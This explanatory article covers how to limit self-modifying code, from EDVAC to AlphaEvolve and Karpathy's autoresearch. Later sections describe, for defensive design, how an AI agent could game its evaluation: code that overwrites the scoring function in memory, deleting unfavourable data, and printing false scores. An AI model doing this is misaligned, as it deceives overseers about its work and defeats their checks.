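# Controlling self-modifying code: limits on where code may change and when data may run, and what they mean for open-ended AI

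## What self-modifying code is and what limits on it are for

Self-modifying code changes its own instructions, or generates and runs new ones, while it is running. Web browsers use it to speed up scripts in web pages, operating systems use it to load programs, and malware authors use it to hide what their programs do. It also interests researchers who want software to improve itself or keep producing new things. *Curb your self-modifying code* (Christen, 2022) lists software security, artificial general intelligence and open-ended evolution among its applications. Self-modifying code is difficult to control because the changes a program makes to itself can be harmful. One limit that addresses this problem restricts which parts of a program automatic changes may alter, and another restricts when something handled as data may start to run as code.

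### One memory for instructions and data

A processor executes machine code, which consists of numbers that stand for operations such as "add" or "jump" and for what they act on. People rarely write machine code directly. They write source code, which is the text of a program in a language such as Python or C. A compiler translates source code into another form, usually machine code, before the program runs. An interpreter reads the source code, or a compact version of it, and carries out each step itself. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler generates machine code while the program is running, usually for the parts that run most often.

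Nearly all modern computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, an arrangement that dates from the mid-1940s. Operators of ENIAC, an early electronic calculator, set up each problem with cables and switches. *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (von Neumann, 1945), which describes the design for ENIAC's successor, calls it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ", with interchangeable parts. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) quotes ENIAC's co-designer J. Presper Eckert, who argued that internal storage would cut set-up time and spare designers from guessing how much memory programs and data would each need. His colleague John Mauchly pointed out in 1947 that if instructions are stored in the same way as numbers, one set of instructions can modify another.

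In such a machine, a byte is code when the processor fetches it as an instruction and data when an instruction reads or writes it, so the same byte can be both. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (Touili and Ye, 2019) gives an example for a simplified machine on which the byte ff means "push" (put a value on the stack, a temporary store) and 0c means "jump". The program holds the bytes ff 0b, "push 0b", starting at address 2. A later instruction, an ordinary "move" of the kind programs use to store numbers, writes 0c to address 2. The bytes there are now 0c 0b, "jump to 0b", and the processor will jump if it returns to that address.

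### Four ways for a program to change

Overwriting an instruction in memory, as in that example, is the oldest form of self-modification. EDVAC programs would have done it constantly, because the 1945 design offered no other way to end a loop, branch on a condition or step through a table. Von Neumann restricted the practice. As Haigh and colleagues explain, one of the 32 bits in each memory word marked the word as instruction or data, and a write to an instruction word changed only its address field, which specifies where to fetch a number or where to jump. A program could change which number an instruction subtracted but could not turn the subtraction into a jump. Later designs dropped the restriction. They also added conditional jumps, and index registers that let an instruction work through a table without being rewritten, so most programmers no longer needed the technique. Older software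 still contains many examples. A post in the comp.compilers archive counts modified instructions or instruction fields in three organisations' programs, written in assembler, a readable notation for machine code. The totals come to about 270 per million lines in one organisation and about 8,200 in another.

A program can also generate new machine code and leave the old code alone. For example, a Java program that adds up a million numbers may start under an interpreter. Once the loop has run often enough, a JIT compiler writes machine code for it into fresh memory, and the processor runs that code instead. Maebe and De Bosschere point out in *Instrumenting self-modifying code* (2003) that optimising JIT compilers also keep changing code already in memory, mainly for speed. The difference mattered for their work on debugging tools, because the tools of the time could follow newly generated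 code but not changes to code they had already processed.

Editing source code and restarting is slower and simpler. For example, a program opens its own Python file, changes the line `step = 1` to `step = 2`, saves the file and launches it again. The change takes effect only in the new copy.

The remaining form is to change text that an interpreter or an AI model acts on. MITRE's *CWE-913*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a website that saves visitors' messages to a file and displays them with a PHP command that also runs any PHP code in the file. The programmer meant the file to hold only data. If a visitor leaves a message containing a command that lists the server's files, that command runs every time somebody views the messages. Something similar can happen when an AI agent (a language model connected to tools) reads a file of its own notes before each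 task. If it adds the line "skip the tests when time is short", its later behaviour may change even though no program file has. The comparison is loose, since an interpreter carries out the text exactly, while a model may follow, misread or ignore it.

People disagree about how many of these forms count as self-modifying code. On the mailing list of the Unix Heritage Society, a contributor signing as Noel reserves the term for a program that changes existing instructions, so only overwriting qualifies. Ralph, on the same list, jokes that if JIT compilation counts, a computer runs a single program from the moment it is switched on, which keeps extending itself and discarding pieces. A broad definition can indeed cover most of computing, but researchers who have to prove things about such programs use one anyway. *Certified self-modifying code* (Shao, Cai and Vaynberg, 2007) includes any program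 that loads, generates or mutates code at runtime, and Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* treats a JIT compiler as a case of self-modifying machine code. The broad sense is more useful for questions of control because, in all four forms, instructions that nobody examined when the program was first put into use begin to take effect. Generated machine code, edited source and altered text count only in this broad sense, and the text that an AI model reads is a borderline case.

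### What it is good for, and why engineers avoid it

Programs most often modify their own code to run faster, and JIT compilers are the most common example. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, also replaces some of its own instructions at start-up to suit the processor, so one copy of the system can run on many machines. Hot patchers use self-modification to replace faulty instructions in a program that has to keep running. Buzzetti (2026) notes in *Smocq* that security-critical software widely uses self-modification for such purposes, but engineers have few ways to prove it safe.

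Program search uses changing code to find programs that nobody has written. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) describes one form, genetic programming, in which a computer keeps a population of programs, alters and recombines them at random, and selects those that score best on some measure of quality. The search runs inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what running code can read, write or contact, so that changes cannot reach code outside it. The operators that alter the programs are also code, and letting them change can make the search more efficient, but the outcome is generally unpredictable. The only way to tell better operators from worse is to run the new ones and measure the programs they produce.

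According to Abramsky and colleagues, software engineers do not want self-modifying code because they cannot control it, predict it or analyse it without running it, but researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike processes in software, want it for the same reasons.

Self-modification makes programs harder to analyse. In Touili and Ye's example, a tool that reads the original bytes without tracking the write will find a push where there will later be a jump. Their mathematical model describes a program as a finite set of rules, some of which swap one rule for another, and calls the set in force at a given moment a phase. An ordinary model, with no swapping, can reproduce the same behaviour, so within this model self-modification doesn't let a program compute anything new. But the ordinary model has to keep track of the phase, and *n* rules allow up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> phases, which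 is more than a million for twenty rules. Touili and Ye therefore devised algorithms that work directly on the self-modifying model.

Shao and colleagues point out that most established proof methods assume that code in memory never changes, so they do not cover self-modifying code. Maebe and De Bosschere warn of a hazard in debugging such code. A program may need two separate writes to change one instruction, and the half-changed instruction may be invalid between them.

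Self-modification harms security in two ways. CVE Find's *CWE-1123 Detail* (2019), which reproduces another catalogue entry, says that heavy use of self-modification harms security indirectly by making a product harder to understand, so engineers take longer to find and repair its vulnerabilities. The direct danger is that an attacker can choose the new code. A commenter on the forum post *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code* calls self-modification a special case of arbitrary code execution, the security term for running any code one likes on a machine. That is about right for a program that can write anything and then run it, but a little too strong for one that can change only a number inside one instruction.

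### The trade-off and the two limits

Christen describes control over self-modifying code as a balance between leaving enough freedom to reach possible solutions and imposing enough restriction to avoid security problems and invalid code. Four bytes can hold about 4.3 billion different contents, and each further byte that the program may change multiplies that number by 256. The added contents may include a solution that the smaller space lacked, but they will also include some that crash the program and possibly some that run without error and erase a disk. Restricting changes to the original four bytes would rule out any such solution along with the harmful contents.

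A limit on place defines a permitted region, the part of a program, memory or set of files that automatic changes may alter. The address-field rule in the 1945 EDVAC design was a limit of this kind, fine enough to cut through a single instruction. A limit on transition concerns the code-data transition: the point at which something handled as data starts to run as code, or code starts to be handled as data. Many operating systems impose one through write-xor-execute (W^X), the rule that memory may be writable or executable but not both at once. Christen's prototype combines a limit on place with a limit on transition, and a toy program shows why one alone is too little. Suppose a shop's software holds a `price` of 100 and runs these four lines:

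```
1  formula = "price * 0.9"
2  max_discount = 0.2
3  new_price = run(formula)
4  if new_price >= price * (1 - max_discount): charge(new_price)
```

The command `run` passes text to an interpreter. Between lines 2 and 3, an automatic process may write to memory as it searches for a formula that increases sales. If nothing changes, the formula gives 90, line 4 compares that with a minimum of 80, and the customer pays 90.

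If the only limit is that the process may change nothing but the text in `formula`, it can replace that text with `"delete_orders()"` without breaking the limit. Line 3 then deletes the shop's orders. The limit controls where the process writes, but not what happens to the text afterwards.

With only a limit on transition, line 3 rejects any text except numbers, the word `price` and arithmetic signs, but the process may write to any value in the program. The process sets `formula` to `"price * 0"` and `max_discount` to 1.0. Line 3 accepts the formula because it is plain arithmetic. The limit does not apply to the 1.0, which never runs as code. Line 4 compares 0 with a minimum of 0, so the shop gives its goods away.

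With both limits in force, the process can change only the formula, and the formula can only be arithmetic. This prevents those two failures but not others. The text `"price / 0"` causes an error that stops the program, and `"price * 50"` charges the customer 5,000, because line 4 checks only for prices that are too low. The limit on transition also rules out conditions and item counts, so the process can't introduce a discount for customers who buy more than three items, even if that would be the best rule available. The shop could allow conditions and item counts, but it would then have many more possible formulas to check.

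## A small program that limits its own rewriting

Christen built the prototype on the allagmatic method, a framework that Christen and Olivier Del Fabbro developed for modelling complex systems. Christen's later article, *System Metamodeling of Open-Ended Evolution Implemented with Self-Modifying Code* (2024), explains the method in detail and describes a C# program that writes, checks and stores new C# code. Abramsky and colleagues cite Christen for the view that self-modifying code should be allowed in restricted form for certain applications, a position between those of engineers who avoid it and artificial-life researchers who want it.

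### A fixed layer and a changeable one

The allagmatic method describes every system in the same few terms, which are based on ideas from the philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Alfred North Whitehead. A system consists of entities, each in one of several possible states. An entity's milieu is the set of other entities connected to it. An update function computes each entity's next state from its own state and the states of the entities in its milieu, and an adaptation function can change the update rules and the connections while the system runs. In a model of a forest fire, for example, the entities could be trees, the states "green", "burning" and "burnt", and each tree's milieu the four nearest trees. The update function could make a green tree catch fire if a tree in its milieu is burning.

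Christen proposes a general layer that the code cannot modify and a more concrete layer that it can. The general layer holds the terms themselves, and the concrete layer holds particular versions of them. In the forest model, the program could rewrite the rule for how trees catch fire, but the model would always have trees, neighbours and some update rule.

This still allows many different update functions. If an entity has *k* possible states and *m* neighbours, the function must give a next state for each of *k*<sup>*m*+1</sup> combinations of states, so there are *k*<sup>*k*<sup>*m*+1</sup></sup> possible functions. Two states and two neighbours allow 256. The forest, with three states and four neighbours, allows about 10<sup>116</sup>. As long as the code in that position only computes a next state, none of these functions can add a fourth state or access a file.

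To restrict code to its purpose, Christen suggests giving the program a different set of words for each part of the model. Code that defines an entity would choose from a list of data types. Code for an update rule would combine logical operations on true-or-false values, arithmetic on numbers, and conditions that depend on neighbouring entities. Christen proposes these as ways to build such a system, but the article's experiments are simpler and generate free-standing pieces of code.

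Christen keeps one layer fixed mainly to help people understand what the program invents. If a program could overwrite its entire model, an observer would struggle to tell whether a new piece of code was a rule for spreading fire, a new kind of tree or debris. When the same code sits in the place reserved for update rules, the observer at least knows what it is for. Christen also points out that some changes need no self-modification. Every evolving system gains and loses entities, so a programmer can write ordinary code in advance to handle those changes.

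*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) sorts self-modification by the deepest thing it alters: a local rule, a control rule or mechanism, or the criterion by which the system evaluates results. Christen's proposal puts all three in the changeable layer. The program may write new update rules, new rules for adapting them, and a new "adaptation end", the target at which adaptation aims. The fixed layer guarantees that there is a target, but not that it is sensible. A forest model that set its target at random could adapt towards a forest in which every tree has burnt.

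### Drawing code at random

*Self-Modifying Code in Open-Ended Evolutionary Systems* (Christen, 2022), an earlier version of the article, lists the 107 words from which the C# program builds code. Of these, 77 are C# keywords, such as `int`, `if` and `while`, and 27 are symbols, such as `{`, `+` and `;`. The other three are stand-ins. The program replaces `IDENTIFIER` with a numbered name, `NUMBER` with a random whole number, and `PLACEHOLDER` with a piece of code it has already accepted.

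Christen wanted a list that would not restrict what the code could compute. Four kinds of instruction (load, store, increment and jump) are enough to express any computation, and C# provides them along with many others. The list omits the names in the .NET library, the ready-made code through which C# programs open files or contact websites. Christen describes this omission as a feature of the first prototype and makes no claim about safety, but it prevents the generated code from including the usual command for deleting a file.

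In each round, the program picks a length between two and eight, draws that many words at random and joins them with spaces to form a candidate piece of code. It then passes the candidate to Roslyn, the C# compiler, which works in memory and so avoids the delay of writing files. If the candidate compiles, it passes the acceptance check and the program adds it to a store, which starts empty and supplies the code for later placeholders.

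Christen ran the program several times, for a million rounds each. Most candidates did not compile, but every run produced some valid code. The first of the article's three examples is `char identifier98242 ;`, which declares a variable (a named place for a value) that can hold one character. The second is `{ }`, an empty block, and the third is the two joined together.

These are about what chance would produce. If every length and every word is equally likely, a particular sequence of *n* words has a probability of 1/7 × 1/107<sup>*n*</sup> in each round. For `{ }`, that is about one in 80,000. A simple declaration is more likely than other three-word sequences because any of 15 type keywords can come before the name.

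| Code | Words to draw | Expected number in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| `{ }` | 2 | 12.5 |
| A simple declaration, such as `char identifier98242 ;` | 3 | 1.7 |
| `int identifier7 = 5 ;`, with any name and number | 5 | 0.00001 |
| `while ( true ) { }` | 6 | 0.0000001 |

With an average of 1.7, about one run in six would not draw a single simple declaration.

The store makes some longer pieces much easier to find. Drawing `char`, a name, `;`, `{` and `}` in that order takes about 98 billion rounds on average. But if the store holds only the declaration and the empty block, the program just has to draw `PLACEHOLDER` twice, and one time in four it will fill the two places with the declaration and the block in the right order. That should happen about three times in a million rounds. Christen's program very probably took this route, because the name `identifier98242` appears in both the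 declaration and the longer piece.

The store cannot help with code whose parts do not compile separately. To get `int identifier7 = 5 ;`, the program has to draw all five words in one round, because the compiler rejects `int identifier7 =` and the program throws it away. The program may also be unable to use a variable after declaring it. If it makes up a new number each time it draws `IDENTIFIER`, it can repeat a name only by copying a whole stored piece. It then could not write a simple counter, although its word list contains everything a counter needs.

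### Free words or a template

The program would avoid most of its wasted effort if it could write only declarations. A template could consist of one of the 15 types, a new name and a semicolon. All million candidates would then compile, whereas a million candidates drawn freely from the word list would include only one or two declarations. But the program would never find a sum, a condition or a loop, however long it ran.

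Fix, Probst, Christen and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in Java, in *Open-Ended Automatic Programming Through Combinatorial Evolution*. They first gave their program ready-made snippets with gaps to fill, but concluded that it would produce only logic already in the snippets. So they started again with Java keywords and special characters, and let the program combine up to eight pieces at a time.

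Compiling each candidate took one to three seconds, so the longest simulation, of 1.6 billion rounds, would have taken at least 50 years. Replacing the compiler with regular expressions (patterns for matching text) cut that to about five hours on a desktop computer. The simulation found its first useful pieces within 100,000 rounds, but it took more than a billion to find a method, Java's term for a named block of instructions. Once the store contained a method, the program needed only a few more rounds to build classes (larger units of Java code) that held both a method and a variable.

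The patterns brought back some of the restriction that the researchers had tried to escape. A candidate survived only if it matched a structure they had assigned a value, such as a declaration, a pair of brackets, a method or a class. They assigned no value to conditional statements, so the program would have thrown away a correct `if`. Its most advanced results were empty methods inside classes, with some variables declared beside them.

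However, the patterns kept unfinished pieces that a compiler would reject. One was `protected class NAME`, the opening of a class without its body. The program later found `{ PLACEHOLDER }` and, 308 rounds after that, joined the two into a complete, empty class. Christen's C# program would have discarded the opening line because it keeps only code that compiles. A strict acceptance check stops invalid code from building up in the store, but it also removes unfinished pieces that could later become valid.

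### Passing values in and out

Generated code is of little use unless it can work on values from the program that runs it. In the 2024 article, the program holds the generated code as a string, which is a piece of text, and inserts a value with this command:

```
code.Replace("input", input.ToString())
```

Suppose the text is `int output = input * 2;` and the variable `input` in the running program is 5. The command turns the 5 into a character and replaces every "input" in the text with it, giving `int output = 5 * 2;`. The program compiles and runs this text. It gets the answer back with `Console.WriteLine(output)`, which normally prints a value on the screen. Because the program has already redirected printed output to an object in memory, it can read the result, 10, from there as text.

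Christen calls inserting the 5 a transfer from "code to data", because the value leaves the running program and enters a string, and calls returning the 10 a transfer from "data to code". These labels can mislead a reader interested in security. The 5 begins as an ordinary number and ends up as part of a program the computer executes, so in the usual sense data has become code. The step that needs guarding comes between the two transfers, when the program compiles the string and runs the result. The returned 10 is only a value unless the program inserts it into another piece of code.

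Text replacement is a fragile way to do this, because the `Replace` command knows nothing about C#. Suppose the generated code also uses a variable called `inputRate`:

```
int inputRate = 3;
int output = input * inputRate;
```

With `input` equal to 5, the command produces this:

```
int 5Rate = 3;
int output = 5 * 5Rate;
```

A name in C# cannot begin with a digit, so the new text does not compile. That failure is easy to notice. A worse one occurs if `input` is a `double`, a type that can hold fractions, with the value 5.0. C# converts this value to the text "5", so the line `double output = input / 2;` becomes `double output = 5 / 2;`. The new line compiles, but C# discards the fraction when it divides one whole number by another, so the answer is 2 instead of 2.5.

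The danger is greater if `input` holds text, because a user can then add instructions to the program by filling in a value. For example, a user could enter `1; while (true) { }` where the program expects a quantity. The line `int output = input;` would then become a valid assignment followed by a loop that never ends.

A typed parameter avoids all of these failures. The generated code becomes a function that declares the type of value it accepts, such as `int Calculate(int input)`. The program compiles this function before supplying any value, then calls it with 5. The name `inputRate` doesn't change because nothing edits the text, and a parameter of type `double` keeps its type, so 5.0 divided by 2 gives 2.5. If the parameter accepts text, the function receives `1; while (true) { }` as a string it can store or display, and the program never compiles that string. The function can also return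 its answer as a number instead of printing it as text.

Roslyn, which Christen already uses, allows a partial repair. It can turn code into a syntax tree, which records each name, number and operator separately, so a program could replace the name `input` without changing `inputRate`. The program would still have to write 5.0 as a `double` and insert text as a quoted value, so passing the value as a parameter is simpler and less error-prone. Neither repair restricts what the generated code does with the value.

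### How much the compile check establishes

*Reflection and Hyper-Programming in Persistent Programming Systems* (2010) describes several systems that generate new code and add it to themselves as they run. Some first check the code for type errors, such as treating a word as a number, while others try to run it without any check. Christen's program belongs to the first group, since the C# compiler checks grammar, names and types.

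But a compiler does not check whether code does anything useful. `char identifier98242 ;` declares a variable that nothing uses, and `{ }` contains no instructions. Christen gave the program no objective, so no evaluator (a program that scores how well a candidate does its task) compared the candidates. The runs therefore show that random drawing and a compile check can fill a store with valid C#, but not whether a program working under these limits could solve a problem or whether the limits would rule out the best solution.

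Compiling also doesn't establish that code will stop. The loop `while ( true ) { }` uses only words on Christen's list, and it compiles, but it runs until something outside it stops it. No compiler could catch every such case because, as Abramsky and colleagues note, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually halt. Christen's program is very unlikely to draw this loop in a million rounds, but that protection is accidental, and a better search method, or a few hundred billion more rounds with `{ }` in the store, would probably remove it.

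The compile check also does little to prevent harm. The generated code can't reach files or networks because its vocabulary doesn't include the libraries for them. A researcher who wanted more capable programs would probably add that vocabulary early on, and the compiler would accept a command to delete a file as readily as one to read it. The prototype would then need another limit, such as a sandbox.

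The limits depend on the correctness of code outside the permitted region, which the program does not rewrite. This trusted base consists of the compiler, the store, the part that draws the words, and the commands that pass values in and out. The `Replace` command belongs to it, so the error with 5.0 is a fault in the control mechanism. The error would affect generated code that was correct when the compiler first accepted it.

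### The comparison with genes

Christen sees "intriguing analogies" between these control mechanisms and gene regulation, which is how cells control which of their genes are active. Almost every cell in a human body carries the same genes, but a liver cell and a nerve cell use different ones. Proteins called transcription factors attach to particular sites on the DNA and make the cell read nearby genes more or less often. The cell makes those proteins from other genes, so the genome encodes part of the machinery that controls its own use.

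Gene regulation compares well with the limit on transition. A gene can sit in a cell for years as stored information and takes effect only when the cell reads it and makes a product from it. Regulation controls that step, much as a check on generated code controls whether a string may run. Regulation also acts at specific sites, which resembles a limit on place. But transcription factors do not normally rewrite the genes they control, whereas Christen's program produces new code. A program that switches existing pieces of code on and off would be closer to gene regulation.

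Lalejini (2020) evolves programs of that kind. Each program consists of modules, and while running it can adjust which module responds to a call from another part of the code. This lets it change its behaviour to suit the situation without changing any module. *Genotype Regulation by Self-modifying Instruction-Based Development on Cellular Automata* is closer to Christen's approach. Its artificial cells have "coding" genes that carry out steps of development and "non-coding" genes that are instructions for changing other genes. In tests, these cells grew structures from a single seed and copied existing ones.

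Switching modules is easier to control than rewriting them, because an engineer can inspect every module before the program starts. The engineer would still have to consider combinations, since two harmless modules can do damage if they run in the wrong order. A program that can only switch modules also can't create new ones, so it can't provide the kind of novelty that Christen wants from self-modifying code.

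## Choosing which parts may change

Most programs are not already divided into fixed and changeable parts, so someone has to decide which parts may change. In *Toward architecting self-coding information systems*, Falcão, Elberzhager and Vaidhyanathan (2026) discuss software that writes and installs parts of its own source code while in use. They say its designers must plan what can change, how likely the change is, when it happens, who makes it and what it costs. They also note that engineers still lack standard designs for limiting the scope of such changes. A workable procedure is to list everything that affects the program's behaviour, decide which items automatic changes may alter, and look for ways an allowed change could affect a part that must stay fixed.

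### Drawing the boundary

The list has to include more than source code. Suppose the shop from the earlier example lets an AI agent improve its pricing code. Prices also depend on the build script that assembles the program, the libraries it loads, and a settings file that holds the largest allowed discount. If a language model suggests prices, they depend on its stored prompt too.

Settings are easy to overlook. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a coding agent made up of a language model and a harness, the program that gives the model tools and runs its commands. The harness was using the wrong Python installation. Switching to each project's own installation raised the number of solved tasks from 45 to 55 out of 150, without any change to the model.

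The evaluator, the acceptance check, the logs and the definition of the boundary all belong outside the region that automatic changes may edit. Changes to the evaluator can raise the score without improving the program, and changes to the acceptance check can allow any later change to pass. Logs need protection because people use them to find out what went wrong. The boundary definition needs it because a process that can edit the list of editable files can add every other file to it. The same reasoning applies to protected instruction files for AI agents.

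Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) followed this principle in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, where AI agents rewrote programs that train neural networks. In one task, the agents had to shorten the training of an image classifier while keeping its accuracy at or above 96%. A script outside the editable code measured the time, so an agent could not just print a smaller number. The agents cut the time from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds. In another task, a protected program read the score from a log, and the researchers checked whether any edits had changed that program or the evaluator.

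Permission to read and permission to write are separate decisions. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), an agent that improves a harness may read the results of validation tests but may write only to the harness and a workspace. The final test starts after the agent's chosen version is frozen. In *SoL-Pi* (2026), the researchers fix the measures of success, and how much loss of ability they will tolerate, before the search begins.

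An allowed change can still affect a forbidden part without editing it. If the shop's pricing code and its evaluator run in the same Python process, an agent could put these lines in the pricing code:

```
import evaluator
evaluator.score = lambda prices: 1000000
```

They replace the scoring function in memory, so every candidate may now score a million. The file `evaluator.py` stays the same, so comparing files would not reveal the change. Running the evaluator in a separate process prevents this. But if the evaluator reads past sales from a file that the pricing code can write to, the code could still raise its score by deleting the sales that lower it.

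To find such routes, a designer can list everything that each forbidden part reads, loads or calls. Anything on that list that an allowed change can alter needs protection, and the designer then has to check whatever that item depends on in the same way.

### AlphaEvolve's marked blocks

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs. The user supplies a working program and puts the comments `# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END` around each part that may change. The user also writes a function, `evaluate`, that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores.

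AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from a database and gives a language model that program, its scores and some other good programs. The model replies with edits, each giving a piece of existing code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the result and stores the new program with its scores. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) notes.

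This arrangement lets a program safely change its own measure of progress. In one task, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The program uses a loss function to measure how close it is to a solution, and AlphaEvolve rewrote that function, adding random noise to the target. The evaluator rounded the program's answer to remove numerical error and counted the multiplications required, without using the loss. The search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method found in the previous 56 years.

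A well-placed block can also reduce the checking that new code needs. Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, first finds the machines that can run a job and then ranks them. AlphaEvolve changed only the ranking function. A poor function could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without enough memory. The new one recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. (A function that never finished would still hold up the scheduler, so the block does not remove the need for a time limit.)

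The same researchers let AlphaEvolve edit the low-level code that a compiler had produced for part of a language model. The edits made the main computation 32% faster, but any edit could have changed its results. So the researchers compared every edited version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

Google now offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service in which customers run the evaluator themselves. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, AlphaEvolve only sends candidates and receives scores. This keeps the search separate from the evaluator, but the candidates still run on customers' machines, and customers are responsible for security there.

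A fixed evaluator can also be wrong. InfoQ (2026) warns that the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for example by producing fast code with subtle errors that the tests miss. Google Cloud recommends requiring every candidate to be correct, so that speed cannot compensate for a wrong answer.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users to check that code outside the blocks has not changed, reject code that uses commands such as `exec` and `setattr`, and keep the scoring code in a separate file that the model cannot see. The first two measures would miss the two lines that replaced the shop's scoring function, because those lines are inside the block and use none of the forbidden commands. Hiding the scoring code would make the function's name harder to guess, but running that code in a separate process would give stronger protection.

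### Autoresearch and its single file

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) gives an AI agent a small program for training a language model and lets it experiment overnight. The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. This allows about 12 experiments an hour. An analyst has named this pattern "the Karpathy Loop" (Fortune, 2026).

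The repository's README lists three files that matter:

| File | Contents | Who edits it |
|---|---|---|
| `train.py` | The model and its training code | The agent |
| `prepare.py` | Data preparation, fixed constants and the evaluation function | Nobody, during the experiments |
| `program.md` | Instructions for the agent | The human |

Karpathy lets the agent edit only one file, to keep the work manageable and the changes easy to review. According to *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), `program.md` also forbids the agent from installing packages or changing the evaluation.

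The code does not enforce these instructions. According to *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of online notes, nothing technical stops the agent from removing the time limit or altering the evaluation function. The notes conclude that the prompt is enough for this set-up, at least with Anthropic's Claude. That may be reasonable for a small experiment whose owner reads the results in the morning, but it relies on the agent's cooperation.

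Making `prepare.py` read-only would not be enough either. The editable `train.py` imports the time limit and decides when to stop. It also calls the evaluation function and prints the score, which the agent then copies into a results file. An agent could leave `prepare.py` alone and change `train.py` to train for ten minutes or print any score. A safer version would have a separate program start the training, stop it after five minutes, test the model and write the log. That program would still have to run the model code from `train.py`, so it should accept only predictions from that code and calculate the score itself.

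### How large the region should be

A permitted region can be as small as part of one instruction or as large as a whole program.

| Region | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The address field in the 1945 EDVAC design | An engineer can list every possible change | Cannot add new steps |
| Function | Borg's ranking function | Has set inputs and outputs, so it is easy to test and replace | Cannot correct a fault in the code that calls it |
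| Marked blocks | AlphaEvolve | Can change related code in several places | Needs a tool to check that the rest stayed the same |
| File | `train.py` | The operating system can make other files read-only | May mix code that should change with code that should not |
| Whole program | The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own source code | Puts the most improvements within reach | Every safeguard has to be outside the program |

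A function is safest when it receives only the information it needs. In the algebraic geometry project *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), AlphaEvolve may change only one function, which takes a fixed list of numbers and returns a ranking.

An engineer who wants simple enforcement can choose a whole file as the part that may change, because operating systems control access to files and not to individual functions. *Self-Harness* (2026) allows changes to one file that defines an agent's harness. The model, tools and evaluator stay fixed, which also makes it easier to attribute a better score to the new harness.

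Larger regions make the search harder. In a program with 1,000 editable positions, each holding one of 32 possible instructions, every position has 31 alternatives, so there are 1,000 × 31 = 31,000 ways to change one position. There are 499,500 pairs of positions and 31 × 31 = 961 ways to change each pair, which gives about 480 million ways to change two positions. In general, there are C(*n*, *k*) × 31<sup>*k*</sup> ways to change *k* out of *n* positions, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose the positions.

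| Editable positions | Single changes | Double changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31,000 | 480,019,500 |
| 50 | 1,550 | 1,177,225 |

At one test per second, trying every combination of two changes would take about 15 years if 1,000 positions may change and two weeks if only 50 may. But if the program needs a change outside those 50 positions, the search can't find it.

A smaller region therefore helps only if the designer has some idea where the solution lies. Suppose exactly one double change would fix the program. Limiting the search to 50 positions makes it about 408 times shorter. But if the designer picks those positions at random, the chance that they include both needed positions is about 1 in 408, which cancels the advantage.

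On the matrix task, Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse when it could change only the loss function than when it could change the whole file. They ran this comparison on one task, but the successful edits suggest a reason for the result. These edits changed the optimiser (the part that adjusts the program's current solution), the starting values and the range of settings to try, as well as the loss function. A search confined to the loss function could not have made most of those changes.

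Language models also make a large region easier to search, because they do not try changes at random. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, changed a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and used millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, but it also uses stronger models and gives them more information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of region size.

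Code size still matters when a language model makes the edits, because the model has to read the code. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends no more than 50 files and 4,000 to 5,000 lines in total. Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* warns against allowing too little to change. If the editable block permits only a simple formula with one adjustable number, an ordinary program could try the possible values and AlphaEvolve would be unnecessary.

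Another option is to let agents change a large region of the code but divide the work among them. Ning and colleagues told each of ten agents to focus on a different aspect of a training program, such as its architecture or its optimiser. After 200 trials, these agents had improved the starting score by 0.73%, compared with 0.60% for ten agents without assigned roles and 0.52% for one agent. The differences are small. The roles were suggestions in a prompt, so they guided the search without limiting what the agents could change.

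### Using tests to choose the place

GenProg, an early program-repair system, used tests to decide where to make changes. An engineer gave it a faulty program, at least one test that failed because of the fault, and other tests that passed. GenProg recorded which statements each test executed and concentrated on those that the failing tests used, especially if the passing tests did not use them. To limit the search further, it only deleted existing statements or copied them from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that a programmer who had made a mistake in one place had probably done the same thing correctly in another.

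*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 bugs. The study covered eight programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014). A successful repair took an average of 96 minutes and cost $7.32.

Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). Most of the patches did not even produce the right outputs for the tests used to evaluate them, but errors in the evaluation software had let them pass. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to deleting part of the program. Some removed useful features or introduced security vulnerabilities.

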